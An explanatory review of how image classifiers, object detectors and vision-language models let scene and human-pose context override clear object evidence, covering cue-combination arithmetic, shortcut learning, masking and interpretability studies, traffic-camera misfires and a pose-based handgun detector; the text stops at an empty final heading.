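# When contextual cues about human behaviour override direct evidence in model judgments

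## What does it mean for context to override the evidence?

Image recognition software identifies an object in a picture by both its appearance and its surroundings. In most photographs the two suggest the same answer, but they conflict when someone holds a banana to one ear as a joke. The object is yellow, curved and tapered, but the raised arm and the hand beside the head are typical of a phone call. If the software answers "phone" rather than "banana", it has relied more on the person's pose than on the object's appearance.

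*Object evidence* is what the object's own pixels show, such as the colour, curve and stem in this photograph. *Scene context* is the place and the other objects in the image, such as an office with a desk and a monitor, or a kitchen with a fruit bowl. *Action context* is what a person in the image is doing, including pose, grip and gesture, such as the hand at the ear. Context *overrides* the object evidence when it determines the answer even though the object is clearly visible and its pixels support a different one.

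Much of the computer vision literature uses "context" more loosely. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 265 publications, defines context as any visual or non-visual information that aids understanding of a scene. Its "local context" includes the object's own appearance and the pixels next to it. This definition works for building a detector, but a study of override needs the narrower one, because a conflict between object and context is hard to state if the object is part of the context.

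Some of the systems in question are image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture. Others are object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it, usually with a confidence score. There are also vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text, so a user can ask one whether a picture contains a banana or have it describe the scene.

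A *hallucination* is a report of an object, action or place that the image or video does not contain. Researchers usually score reports by *precision*, the share of reported objects that are real, and *recall*, the share of real objects that the system reports. Suppose 100 photographs show people holding an object to one ear, a phone in 50 and a banana in the other 50. A detector that labels every object a phone finds all the phones, so its recall for phones is 100%, but half of its reports are false, so its precision for phones is 50%. Its recall for bananas is zero.

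### Why use context at all

An object detector that ignores the surroundings makes many mistakes. *Using the Forest*, an early paper on combining local and whole-image information, calculates that if a detector for one kind of object raises one false alarm in every ten images, a system with detectors for 1,000 kinds will raise about 100 false alarms in each image. The paper proposes first computing some features of the whole image, then using them to estimate how likely each kind of object is to be present, where it should be, and how large. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* uses the same idea, modelling the correlation between simple visual features measured across an entire scene and the objects in that scene.

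Context helps most when the object is hard to make out. Jamali and colleagues give the example of a keyboard in a poor-quality image, which is hard to identify alone but easy to guess when it lies on a desk in front of a monitor. What a person is doing can help in the same way. Gupta, Kembhavi and Davis (2009), in *Observing Human-Object Interactions*, built a system in which the action and the object constrain each other, so that it can recognise both when appearance alone is not enough to tell them apart from alternatives. It could do this from still images, without motion information. The earlier *Objects in Action* combined object recognition and action understanding in one probabilistic model of video.

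Some settings are more informative than others. In a review of research on context in human vision, Oliva and Torralba contrast a plate, which one expects on a table but may also find on a shelf, with a fire hydrant, which always stands on the pavement. They expect recognition to be more accurate when the link between object and setting is strong. A strong link should also do more harm in the rare cases where the object appears somewhere unusual, and how much more can be calculated from the way the cues are combined.

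### The rule for combining cues

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a cue is under one hypothesis than under another. For two hypotheses, such as "phone" and "banana", Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the object × likelihood ratio of the context

The prior odds compare the probabilities of the two hypotheses before anyone looks at the picture, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The rule is valid if the cues are independent given the object. This means that in photographs of bananas, knowing the person's pose does not help predict how the banana looks, and the same holds for photographs of phones.

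Take even prior odds, and some illustrative figures. Among photographs of people holding phones, 40% show the hand at the ear. Among photographs of people holding bananas, 1% do. The likelihood ratio of the context is then 0.4 / 0.01 = 40 in favour of the phone. (It holds for people behaving as they ordinarily do, and it changes once somebody can arrange the pose on purpose.)

Suppose the picture is blurred, and the smear in the person's hand looks somewhat more like a banana than a phone, favouring banana by 5 to 1. The posterior odds are 1 × 1/5 × 40 = 8, or 8 to 1 for phone, which is a probability of 8/9, about 89%. Now suppose the view is clear, and the object evidence favours banana by 1,000 to 1. The odds are 1 × 1/1,000 × 40 = 0.04, and the probability of a phone falls to about 4%. The hand at the ear favours phone by 40 to 1 in both cases, so with even prior odds, "phone" is the better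 answer only if the object evidence favours banana by less than 40 to 1.

An observer who answers "phone" to the blurred picture will be wrong about this particular banana but right in eight of nine such cases, so relying on context is reasonable. People also have good grounds for doing so. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that people shown low-resolution images recognised objects about as accurately from context alone, with the appearance withheld, as from appearance alone. Answering "phone" to the clear picture is a different kind of mistake. An observer who starts from even odds must either treat the hand at the ear as evidence of more than 1,000 to 1 for a phone, at least 25 times its real strength, or treat a plain view of a banana as evidence of less than 40 to 1 for a banana. Either error produces an override, but they need different repairs because the first is a fault in how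 the system weighs the surroundings and the second is a fault in how well it sees.

Assuming even prior odds favours the banana. If people held phones 20 times as often as bananas, the odds of a phone in the clear view would rise from 0.04 to 0.8, and its probability to 44%, without any error in reasoning. A sharp close-up of a banana presumably favours banana by far more than 1,000 to 1, so the practical conclusion still holds. But a wrong answer alone does not prove that context overrode the evidence, because one also has to know roughly how strong the object evidence was.

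*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), a study of vision-language models and objects in unlikely settings, similarly divides an image into the region that holds the object and the context around it. According to the paper, context dominates when the evidence from the region is weak. Taken alone, that describes reasonable reliance on context, as the rule above recommends. Yet one of the paper's leading examples is a train in an office, which it calls prominent and which OpenAI's GPT-5 failed to recognise. If the train is as plain to the model as it is to a person, this is an override. If the model's image processing yields only a weak signal for the train, the model may be weighing its cues sensibly but working from poor visual information. One can test this by cropping the picture to the train alone. The model should then name the train easily if context was overriding the evidence, and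 still struggle if the signal was weak.

The rule is a standard for judging a model's result. Present-day vision-language models do not multiply three numbers in this way. Their weighting is spread over a network shaped by training, largely by how often objects and settings occur together in the data.

### Counting the same cue twice

The independence condition is easy to break. When a hand is at an ear, the forearm is raised beside the face. Suppose the two always occur together, so that the 40% of phone photographs and 1% of banana photographs that show a hand at an ear are the same ones that show a raised forearm. The forearm then also has a likelihood ratio of 40. A system that treats hand and forearm as independent multiplies the two ratios and gets 40 × 40 = 1,600 for the pose. The correct ratio is still 40, because the forearm adds no information once the hand's position is known.

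| Object evidence | How the system counts the pose | Odds, phone to banana | Probability of phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, 5 to 1 for banana | once (40) | 8 | 89% |
| Blurred, 5 to 1 for banana | twice (1,600) | 320 | 99.7% |
| Clear, 1,000 to 1 for banana | once (40) | 0.04 | 4% |
| Clear, 1,000 to 1 for banana | twice (1,600) | 1.6 | 62% |

Double counting doesn't change the answer for the blurred picture, but it makes the system far too confident in it. For the clear picture, it reverses the answer. The result is an override even though every figure in the calculation is accurate.

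Most real cues partly overlap, so each new cue should count only for what it adds once the others are known. If, among people with a hand at the ear, 60% of those holding phones tilt their heads towards the hand and 40% of those holding bananas do, the tilt multiplies the odds of a phone by 1.5. The whole pose then multiplies the odds by 60, and the object that clearly looks like a banana has about a 6% chance of being a phone.

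Overlap can also arise between the object and the context. A detector's box around something held at the ear will usually include fingers and part of the ear, so the object score already contains some information about the pose. Adding a separate term for the pose counts the hand twice. The scene can also be counted twice, once through prior odds computed from the whole picture, as in *Using the Forest*, and again through a likelihood ratio for the same background. A hand wrapped round a banana hides part of it, so the object evidence should be compared with that from other partly covered bananas and phones, rather than from bananas in a bowl.

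### Holding the object fixed

We can test for override by changing only the context around an object and checking whether the model's answer changes. For example, two pictures could show the same banana, pixel for pixel, in a hand at waist height and in a hand at the ear. If a model identifies a banana in the first picture and a phone in the second, only the context can explain the difference.

If the model gives probabilities as well as answers, the test can also measure how much weight it puts on context. Dividing the model's odds of "phone" for one picture by its odds for the other cancels the prior odds and the object's likelihood ratio, which are the same in both, and leaves the ratio of the two contexts' likelihood ratios. If a hand at waist height is equally common with phones and bananas, moving the banana to the ear should multiply the odds of "phone" by 40. A model that counts the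 pose twice would multiply them by 1,600. The comparison can therefore reveal excessive weight on context even when no answer changes, as with the blurred picture, where both models answer "phone".

A change in the model's answer when the context changes counts as override only if the object is clear. In one well-known demonstration, the same black blob appears in several blurred scenes. Depending on the scene, it looks like a plate, a bottle, a mobile phone, a car, a pedestrian or a shoe, although its pixels are identical apart from some rotation. Viewers are not wrong to rely on context here, because the blob itself gives little evidence of what it is. A test for override should therefore first check that the model can name the object correctly alone or in neutral surroundings.

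The test is fairly easy for scenes, since one can paste the same object onto another background. It is harder for actions, because changing the action often changes how the object looks. Raising a banana to the ear, for example, changes its angle, its lighting and how much of it the fingers cover. This may be one reason why there are fewer direct tests of action context than of scene context.

Several well-designed studies come close to the test but don't quite match it. In a small preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues took 50 yes-or-no questions about ordinary images and changed the object each question asked about, keeping the image and the correct answer the same. They replaced objects that were present with present ones that suited the scene less well, and absent objects with absent ones that suited it better. Four vision-language models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall,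 fell from between 96 and 100 on the original questions to about 58 to 61 on the new ones, where guessing would score about 50. Li and colleagues conclude that low-level visual difficulty cannot explain the drop, since the images are the same. But the objects differ, which could also affect the scores. A vehicle at a baseball field, for example, may be smaller or more hidden than the bat in the original question. Another new question asks about a sheep in a picture of a cow, and a wrong "yes" could come from the animals' resemblance as easily as from the rural setting. The size of the drop makes an effect of context very plausible, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

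*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) varies the object differently, by editing natural images to include objects that fit the scene to different degrees. The scene helped the vision-language models in the study identify objects that belonged there and hindered them when the objects did not. The rule predicts this pattern for any system that uses context, sensibly or not. Whether a particular failure is an override again depends on how clearly the model could see the object.

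### Missing the unexpected and reporting the expected

Context can make a model miss a real object that does not suit the surroundings, which lowers recall, or report an absent object that does suit them (a hallucination), which lowers precision. Li and colleagues show that GPT-5 makes both errors. In the office, it finds the computer mouse but misses the train. At a baseball field, it correctly denies that there is a car but reports a sports ball that is not there.

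When the model must name one object, a single mistake can combine both errors. If it reports a phone for the person with the banana, it has missed the banana and invented the phone. Asking a yes-or-no question about each object separates the two errors. The evidence against an absent object also tends to be weaker than the evidence for a present one. A large train is conclusive evidence wherever it stands, whereas ruling out a ball means checking the whole field for something that might be a few pixels wide. A false report of a ball is therefore a hallucination by definition, but more is needed to show that context overrode the evidence.

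Traffic cameras have supplied several cleaner cases, in which the hand at the driver's ear is empty. *Chinese driver gets ticket for scratching his face* (Allen, BBC, 2019) describes a man in Jinan who was fined 50 yuan for "driving while holding a phone" after a camera caught him with his hand raised to his face. The city's traffic authority cancelled the ticket and said that the system identifies a driver's motion and then takes a photograph. If motion alone triggers the report, the object evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever the hand contains, so it cannot count against the context.

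Interia's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu*, a Polish report from September 2026, describes a driver in Athens who faced a 350-euro fine and the loss of his licence for 30 days after a camera system mistook him scratching his ear for using a phone. He avoided the penalty by asking the police for the photograph, which showed no phone. A person could see this by looking at the photograph, so the evidence about the object was available, and the error comes close to a real override by action context. The report also describes a woman whose black seat belt the system failed to detect against her black dress. Context isn't needed to explain that error, because the belt was barely visible.

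A Dutch case is harder to classify. Boing Boing's *man fined for scratching his head* (2024) describes Tim Hansen, who was fined about $400 for using a phone when he was scratching his head. A human reviewer had looked at the photograph and confirmed the fine, so either the picture was unclear or the pose misled the reviewer as well. Hansen, an engineer who works on image-analysis software, suspected that the training photographs included many people with a phone at the ear and few or none with an empty hand there.

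## How does a model learn to rely on context?

Image models can learn to rely on context from the pictures they train on, as Hansen suspected the Dutch camera had. A model learns to link a raised hand with a phone, without anyone programming the link, because the link reduces its average error on those pictures.

Training usually starts with a large set of labelled pictures and a network of adjustable connections. The network receives a picture and assigns a probability to each possible label. The training program computes a *loss*, a number that is high if the correct label got a low probability. It adjusts every connection slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of pictures, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the probabilities and the correct label, not on which pixels produced those probabilities. Relying on any part of the picture that helps to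 predict the label can therefore lower the loss, whether that part belongs to the object, the floor or somebody's arm.

### The skateboard and its rider

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 pictures, half contain a skateboard. A person in a riding stance appears in 95% of the skateboard pictures and in 5% of the others, where the person might be surfing. The board is recognisable in only 70% of the skateboard pictures, because it is often small, blurred or partly hidden by the rider's feet. The model never detects a board in a picture without one.

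A rule that predicts "skateboard" whenever there is a rider gets 475 pictures right in each half and scores 95%. A rule that uses only the board detects 350 of the 500 boards and gets all the other pictures right, so it scores 85%. The best rule predicts "skateboard" if it detects either a rider or a board. If boards are equally easy to recognise with and without a rider, this rule misses 5% × 30% = 1.5% of the skateboards, or 7.5 pictures on average. It also mislabels the 25 pictures of riders without a board, so it scores 96.75%.

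| Rule for answering "skateboard" | Overall accuracy | Boards found when there is no rider | Boards wrongly reported when there is a rider but no board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider alone | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Board alone | 85% | 70% | 0% |
| Rider or board | 96.75% | 70% | 100% |

Once a model uses the rider, learning to see the board adds only 1.75 percentage points, so the model gets much less reward for learning what a skateboard looks like. Learning to see the board better adds even less. If the share of recognisable boards rose from 70% to 90%, a model that looked only for boards would gain 10 points, while a model that also used the rider would gain half a point, from 96.75% to 97.25%.

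The rider-only rule misses every board that lacks a rider, such as one leaning against a wall, but only 25 of the 1,000 pictures are of this kind, so these misses barely affect the average. The combined rule finds most of those boards but still reports a board under every rider. On these figures that is the right choice, because about 85% of pictures with a rider and no recognisable board do contain a board. The model's failure to recognise a board would outweigh the presence of a rider only if the model recognised more than about 95% of boards.

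### Shortcuts that pass the usual tests

Developers normally test a model on pictures set aside at random from the same collection as the training pictures. Riders are equally common in both sets, so the rider-only rule again scores about 95% and the test does not reveal the flaw. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term *shortcut* for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

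"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position instead of appearance. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in training, and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended cue.

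Objects in photographs naturally tend to appear against particular backgrounds. Cows usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to classify a cow on a beach correctly, or that label an empty green hillside a herd of grazing sheep. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

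Some shortcuts don't involve context. The same paper shows an image of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks classify as an elephant. The texture is on the object itself, so the networks are misusing object evidence. A network can also rely on context without taking a harmful shortcut, if the context and the object occur together wherever people use the model.

### Why easy features win

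In the skateboard example, the rider is the more accurate cue, so average error alone explains why a model relies on it. A network may also rely on a cue because it is easy to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this tendency, known as *simplicity bias*, using data in which they controlled how accurate and how simple each feature was. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. A feature that needs only one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in several bands.

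In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. The digit 0 always appeared with a car and the digit 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

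In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% and did not use the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Minimising average error should have favoured the complex features, so the networks' reliance on the simple feature came from the way training searches for a solution.

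These data were mostly artificial, and later researchers have questioned how far the result extends and whether the bias is harmful. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, report the bias on two real image collections, one of water birds and land birds. They define it differently, as dependence on only a few combinations of the input's dimensions. These could describe the bird as well as the background, so the finding supports simplicity bias more than reliance on context. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often credit the same bias with helping networks generalise, since simple rules tend to hold for new data. The paper also argues that the bias can do harm without any obvious shortcut, when some groups in the data are more complex for the model than others.

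Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preferred feature depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

total length = bits to describe the model + number of examples × average bits per label, given the model

A complex feature lengthens the description of the model but shortens the description of each label. Learning it reduces the total description length once there are enough examples that the reduction across all the labels exceeds the length added to the model.

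In the skateboard example, learning to recognise the board would save about 0.49 bits per picture if riders were equally common in both halves of the data, but it saves only about 0.13 when the rider already predicts most labels. If recognising a board adds 1,000 bits to the model, it would be worth learning after about 2,000 pictures without the rider cue, and after about 7,800 with it.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits with two added cues: a colour that was easy to learn but unreliable, and a set of watermarks that was highly predictive but took many examples to learn. As the training set grew, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape in one set-up, and from shape to the watermarks in the other. The theory was good at predicting the training-set size at which the switch occurred, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted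 and observed values.

Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, because regularities such as cows on grass remain. However, Marty and colleagues find that more data can remove a simple shortcut if the object predicts the label better than the shortcut does, but can also teach a model to depend on subtle surroundings that it would not have learned from a smaller dataset. More skateboard pictures in the same proportions would eventually teach a model to recognise the board, but not to ignore the rider, who still helps identify the board when it is hard to see. That would require different pictures or a different training method.

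### People as context for skateboards, phones and rackets

In *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, Nemes and Jordan (2018) measured how much two detectors had come to depend on such pairings. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which objects from 80 categories are outlined and labelled. For each category, they painted every instance grey in a set of 5,000 test images, leaving overlapping objects of other categories untouched. They then ran Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and YOLO, which is faster and does both in a single pass.

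The study scores each category by average precision, which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. The table shows the share of this score that remained after masking.

| Object to detect | Faster R-CNN, people grey | Faster R-CNN, object itself grey | YOLO, people grey | YOLO, object itself grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skateboard | 86.6% | 22.8% | 80.5% | 44.4% |
| Mobile phone | 65.2% | 42.8% | 78.0% | 37.2% |
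| Tennis racket | not listed | not listed | 84.3% | 35.6% |
| Snowboard | 34.8% | at least 91.4% | 60.0% | 87.7% |
| Toothbrush | 48.6% | 59.8% | 22.1% | 58.0% |

For all of these objects, "person" was the most important other category. (Nemes and Jordan list only the 15 or so categories that depend most on context for each detector, and the racket is missing from the Faster R-CNN list.) Hiding the people lowered the detectors' scores for skateboards and phones by between 13% and 35%, though the detectors still depended more on the object itself. For snowboards and toothbrushes, hiding the people lowered the scores more than hiding the object did.

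The detectors hardly used context for most of the categories they detected best. For bears, zebras, buses and trains, masking any other category changed the score by less than 4%. The main exception was the frisbee, where Faster R-CNN's score fell by about 16% when people were masked. The detectors were poor at finding toothbrushes even in unaltered pictures, so it is partly reasonable that they relied heavily on people when the object itself provided weak evidence.

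The masks are imperfect because a grey object keeps its outline, which is probably why Faster R-CNN kept 57.5% of its score for stop signs after every sign was turned grey. A grey human silhouette may also still suggest a person, in which case the study understates how much the detectors use people. But large grey patches are unusual and could disturb a detector for other reasons. The study also removed the person's presence, stance and hands all at once, so it shows that people matter as context, but not that their actions do. Neither detector took pose as a separate input, though some later ones do.

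### The pull of words

Text gives vision-language models a second source of associations. These models usually join an image-processing network to a language model already trained on a large amount of text, which also contains information about which things go together. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, gave two such language models only the name of an object and asked them to choose its setting from eight kinds of scene. In 79% of its answers, one model chose a scene in which the object does occur, and the other did so in 94%.

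These expectations can override what a picture shows. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested 11 models whose internal workings are open to researchers, using images that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted an image as a conflict only if the model preferred the expected answer when it saw no image. On clean images, the models chose the expected answer over the correct one in about 18% to 36% of these conflicts, depending on the model.

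The results partly match the rule for combining cues. A model was more likely to follow the image when the image was clearer, and less likely when the model's expectation was stronger. The two effects added on the log-odds scale, as multiplying likelihood ratios would predict. But the two effects explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between individual cases, so something else about each picture mattered far more.

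A further test used ordinary photographs and yes-or-no questions. Three models from the LLaVA family lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without it. Vankadaru and DuTell found that the text-only answer was mostly a habitual "yes" or "no", so the drop mainly reflects response bias and is weak evidence of what the models expect to find in a scene.

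Expectation also leads models to report absent objects. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models about objects that were missing from a picture but often appear with the objects in it. The models wrongly answered "yes" to about 13% to 16% of the questions. The paper attributes such errors to language, but models also learn which objects occur together from their training images, and the error rate alone cannot show which source caused the errors.

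### Why a model answers instead of abstaining

A model that cannot make out the board could say that it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that common scoring methods discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favour a model that always guesses over an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

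Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model shown a rider but no board should answer "skateboard", for an expected score of 0.85. If each wrong answer instead lost nine points, the expected score would be 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, and abstaining would be better. With a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, guessing is better than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 90% for *k* = 9.

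Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Experiments with text models support the part about incentives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training in which an expression of uncertainty earned the same reward as a correct answer. After this training, a model that had rarely abstained declined to answer 55.2% of one set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without greatly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

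None of these experiments used pictures, so applying the argument to vision-language models is an inference. The inference is plausible for yes-or-no questions about objects, which do not allow "unsure" as an answer. The argument explains why a model gives a definite answer, and the model can then use context to pick the most likely one. It explains less about the pirate's eagle, because a model that can see the bird clearly does not need to guess.

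### Naming the scene without naming the object

In their main experiment, Vilas and colleagues tested the reverse association, from object to scene. They showed two vision-language models, LLaVA and InternVL, single objects cut out of their surroundings and placed on a grey background. The models had to choose the original scene from eight options, including bathroom, kitchen, forest and coast. LLaVA was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both scored about 85% when any scene in which the object occurs counted as correct.

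The models did best on objects that are typical of a single kind of scene. An increase of one standard deviation in this typicality roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer in both models, after controlling for the object's size and how common it was. This is what one would expect if the models had learned co-occurrence statistics in training.

The models also had to pick the object's name from eight options, with one wrong option typical of each of the other scenes. When they picked the wrong name, LLaVA still chose the right scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0%. When they picked the correct name, the figures were 65.6% and 60.4%. A model can therefore retrieve the scene without first identifying the object.

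Colour and texture may account for some of this. A broad patch of rock suggests a mountain even to someone who cannot identify it exactly, and both models did much better on outdoor scenes than indoor ones. The experiment also tests only whether models can infer a scene from an object, so it shows that they can associate the two, but not that the scene changes which object they name.

Evidence on that effect was mixed. LLaVA chose the right object name in 62% of the original pictures and 71% of the cut-outs, while InternVL's accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. The surroundings seem to have reduced LLaVA's accuracy and improved InternVL's. However, the models were asked what kind of object was in the picture without being told which object was meant, so LLaVA could have had more than one reasonable choice in a full scene.

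### Where in the network context takes over

Researchers can trace such effects by copying internal signals from one run of a model into another. Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on an original image and on a greyscale copy, which lacked the evidence from colour. They then replaced signals in the original run with those from the greyscale run, a few layers at a time. If a replacement reproduced the effect of removing colour, the evidence from colour must have passed through the replaced signals.

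In all 11 models, the evidence started in the parts of the network that represent the image and reached the part that produces the answer between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers. It followed much the same route whether or not the image matched the model's expectation. Expectation therefore seems to override the image within the model's ordinary process for reading images, without a separate mechanism for conflicts.

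The unexpected object was the most important part of the image. Blurring it reduced the odds of choosing the correct answer over the expected one by an average factor of about 1.8 to 6.8, depending on the model. Greying an area of the same size elsewhere changed the odds by a factor of less than 1.2. When the whole image was blurred, restoring only the object raised the share of correct choices by 10 to 35 percentage points in the nine models tested.

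Sharpening an object that was already clear did not help. Cropping the image to the object made eight of the nine models less likely to answer correctly. The crop removed the scene, but the wording of the question continued to supply the expectation. Cropping can still test for override, but only if the question is also neutral.

Liu and colleagues used a similar method to study false reports of absent objects and found two groups of components. One group, mostly in the middle and later layers, supported the answer more strongly when the model was correct. The other, mostly in early layers and near the ends of the network, had more influence when the model reported an absent object. Damping the second group cut false reports by 40% to 76% in the five models and lowered overall accuracy by at most two points. Damping randomly chosen components did not reduce false reports.

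That is good evidence that the components contribute to the errors. But if a model makes fewer false reports and its overall accuracy still falls, it must be missing more objects that are present. Part of the drop in false reports may then come from a stronger tendency to answer "no".

Liu and colleagues also found that the first group of components supported the wrong answer whenever the model made a mistake. They conclude that the model's visual signals had come to support its expectation. This result is hard to interpret because restoring a component from the original run tends to restore that run's answer, which in these cases was wrong.

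The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different situations. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures in which a visible object contradicted the expected one, so the network had contrary evidence to carry forward. Liu and colleagues asked about objects that were absent, so the rest of the scene could produce a false "yes" without having to overcome any signal from the object.

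## What happens when a detector uses a person's pose to judge what they are holding?

The detectors that Nemes and Jordan tested had learned from their training pictures to rely on people as a cue. Some researchers build in this reliance deliberately, because small objects in people's hands are often too blurred or too hidden to recognise on their own. The designers of such a detector can measure the effect of this cue more easily, since they can run the detector with and without information about the person and compare the results.

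### Searching around the person

The idea predates modern neural networks. *Objects in Action* (2007) and a 2009 system by Gupta, Kembhavi and Davis used it, and in 2010 Yao and Fei-Fei used body pose to help detect objects in sports pictures.

These early systems described an object's appearance only crudely, so other clues could help them a lot. In *Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection*, Gupta, Hariharan and Malik (2015) tested whether context from people would still help a neural network detector, which recognises appearance much better. (This is Saurabh Gupta, not the Abhinav Gupta of the earlier systems.) They chose fifteen kinds of object that people wear, carry or play with, including phones, ties, handbags, skateboards and rackets, and called them "person add-ons".

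The detector first finds each person and crops the picture around them, with a small margin. From the crop, a network estimates the probability that the person has each kind of add-on, and where it would be. To locate an add-on, the network first makes a rough estimate from the whole person, which gives a box 0.6 times as wide and as tall as the person. It then analyzes the inside of that box more closely to get the final position. Without this second step, the average precision of the locations, scored leniently, fell from 30.5 to 16.3 on a scale of 100.

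The detector then makes a map of the picture for each kind of add-on, with a peak wherever somebody seems to have one. To judge a candidate box, the final classifier receives the map values inside the box and the box's own appearance. The table shows what the maps added for some of the objects with two networks, VGG and the smaller, older AlexNet.

| Object | AlexNet alone | AlexNet with person | VGG alone | VGG with person |
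|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball bat | 6.2 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| Baseball glove | 20.0 | 27.1 | 37.5 | 43.2 |
| Skateboard | 28.4 | 29.6 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Tennis racket | 45.4 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| Mobile phone | 16.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Mean of all fifteen | 19.3 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 32.8 |

Using pose improved detection most for bats and gloves. Gupta, Hariharan and Malik suggest that this is because people interact with these objects in a well-defined way, and the objects are not distinctive enough to recognise alone. Phone detection improved little with AlexNet and not at all with VGG. People may hold a phone to the ear, in front of the face or on the lap, so posture is probably a poor guide to where it is.

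Under the rule for combining cues, information about the person should help less as the network gets better at recognising the object. This held for phones and rackets, but the gain for bats grew from 3.3 points with AlexNet to 6.3 with VGG, presumably because the larger network was also better at recognising a batter.

These gains come from more than pose, because the crop also shows the person's clothes and usually part of the bat. A batter's helmet and uniform can contribute as much as the stance. Average precision also doesn't measure how often the detector reported a bat in the hands of a player who had just dropped it.

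### A handgun detector with two branches

In *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020), Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues separated pose from appearance more cleanly. One of their detector's two inputs is a stick figure, which shows neither the gun nor the person's clothes. They wanted to find handguns in surveillance footage, where the gun is often tiny, badly lit or half hidden by the hand, but the holder's body is still easy to make out.

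The detector starts with OpenPose, a program that estimates the positions of 25 points on each person's body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists. The detector then uses the elbow and wrist positions to work out where each hand should be, and cuts out a box around it. If someone grips a gun with both hands, the two boxes overlap and the detector treats them as one.

The first branch is a network that takes only the contents of this box as input and learns to label them "handgun" or "no handgun". Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues trained it on 6,177 hand regions from 3,000 pictures. A program labelled the regions, marking one "handgun" if the hand's box and the gun's box overlapped by at least half the area of the smaller box.

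The second branch looks at the skeleton, drawn as lines on a blank background. To remove the effect of the person's position and distance from the camera, the program first recalculates every point:

new position = (point − neck) / distance from neck to lower spine

Suppose the neck is at (300, 200), in pixels from the top left of the image, with the lower spine 100 pixels below it and a wrist at (400, 210). The wrist's new position is (1.0, 0.1), one torso length to the side of the neck and slightly below it, so the arm reaches out at about shoulder height. If the same person stood twice as far away, the pixel distances would halve, but the wrist's new position would still be (1.0, 0.1).

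A person with a gun often holds it in only one hand. If the network received the whole skeleton with each hand, it would get the same stick figure for the armed hand and the empty one, and could not use it to tell them apart. The detector therefore splits the stick figure down the middle and pairs each hand with its own half.

Each branch turns its input into a list of numbers, and the detector bases its verdict on the two lists joined together. If the joined list feeds straight into the final classification, as the paper's description suggests, the log-odds of a gun are the sum of a contribution from the hand and one from the skeleton, which is equivalent to multiplying two likelihood ratios. Because the branches are trained together, the detector can also learn how much the skeleton adds once the hand is known, and so avoid counting the same grip twice.

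### What the skeleton adds and what it costs

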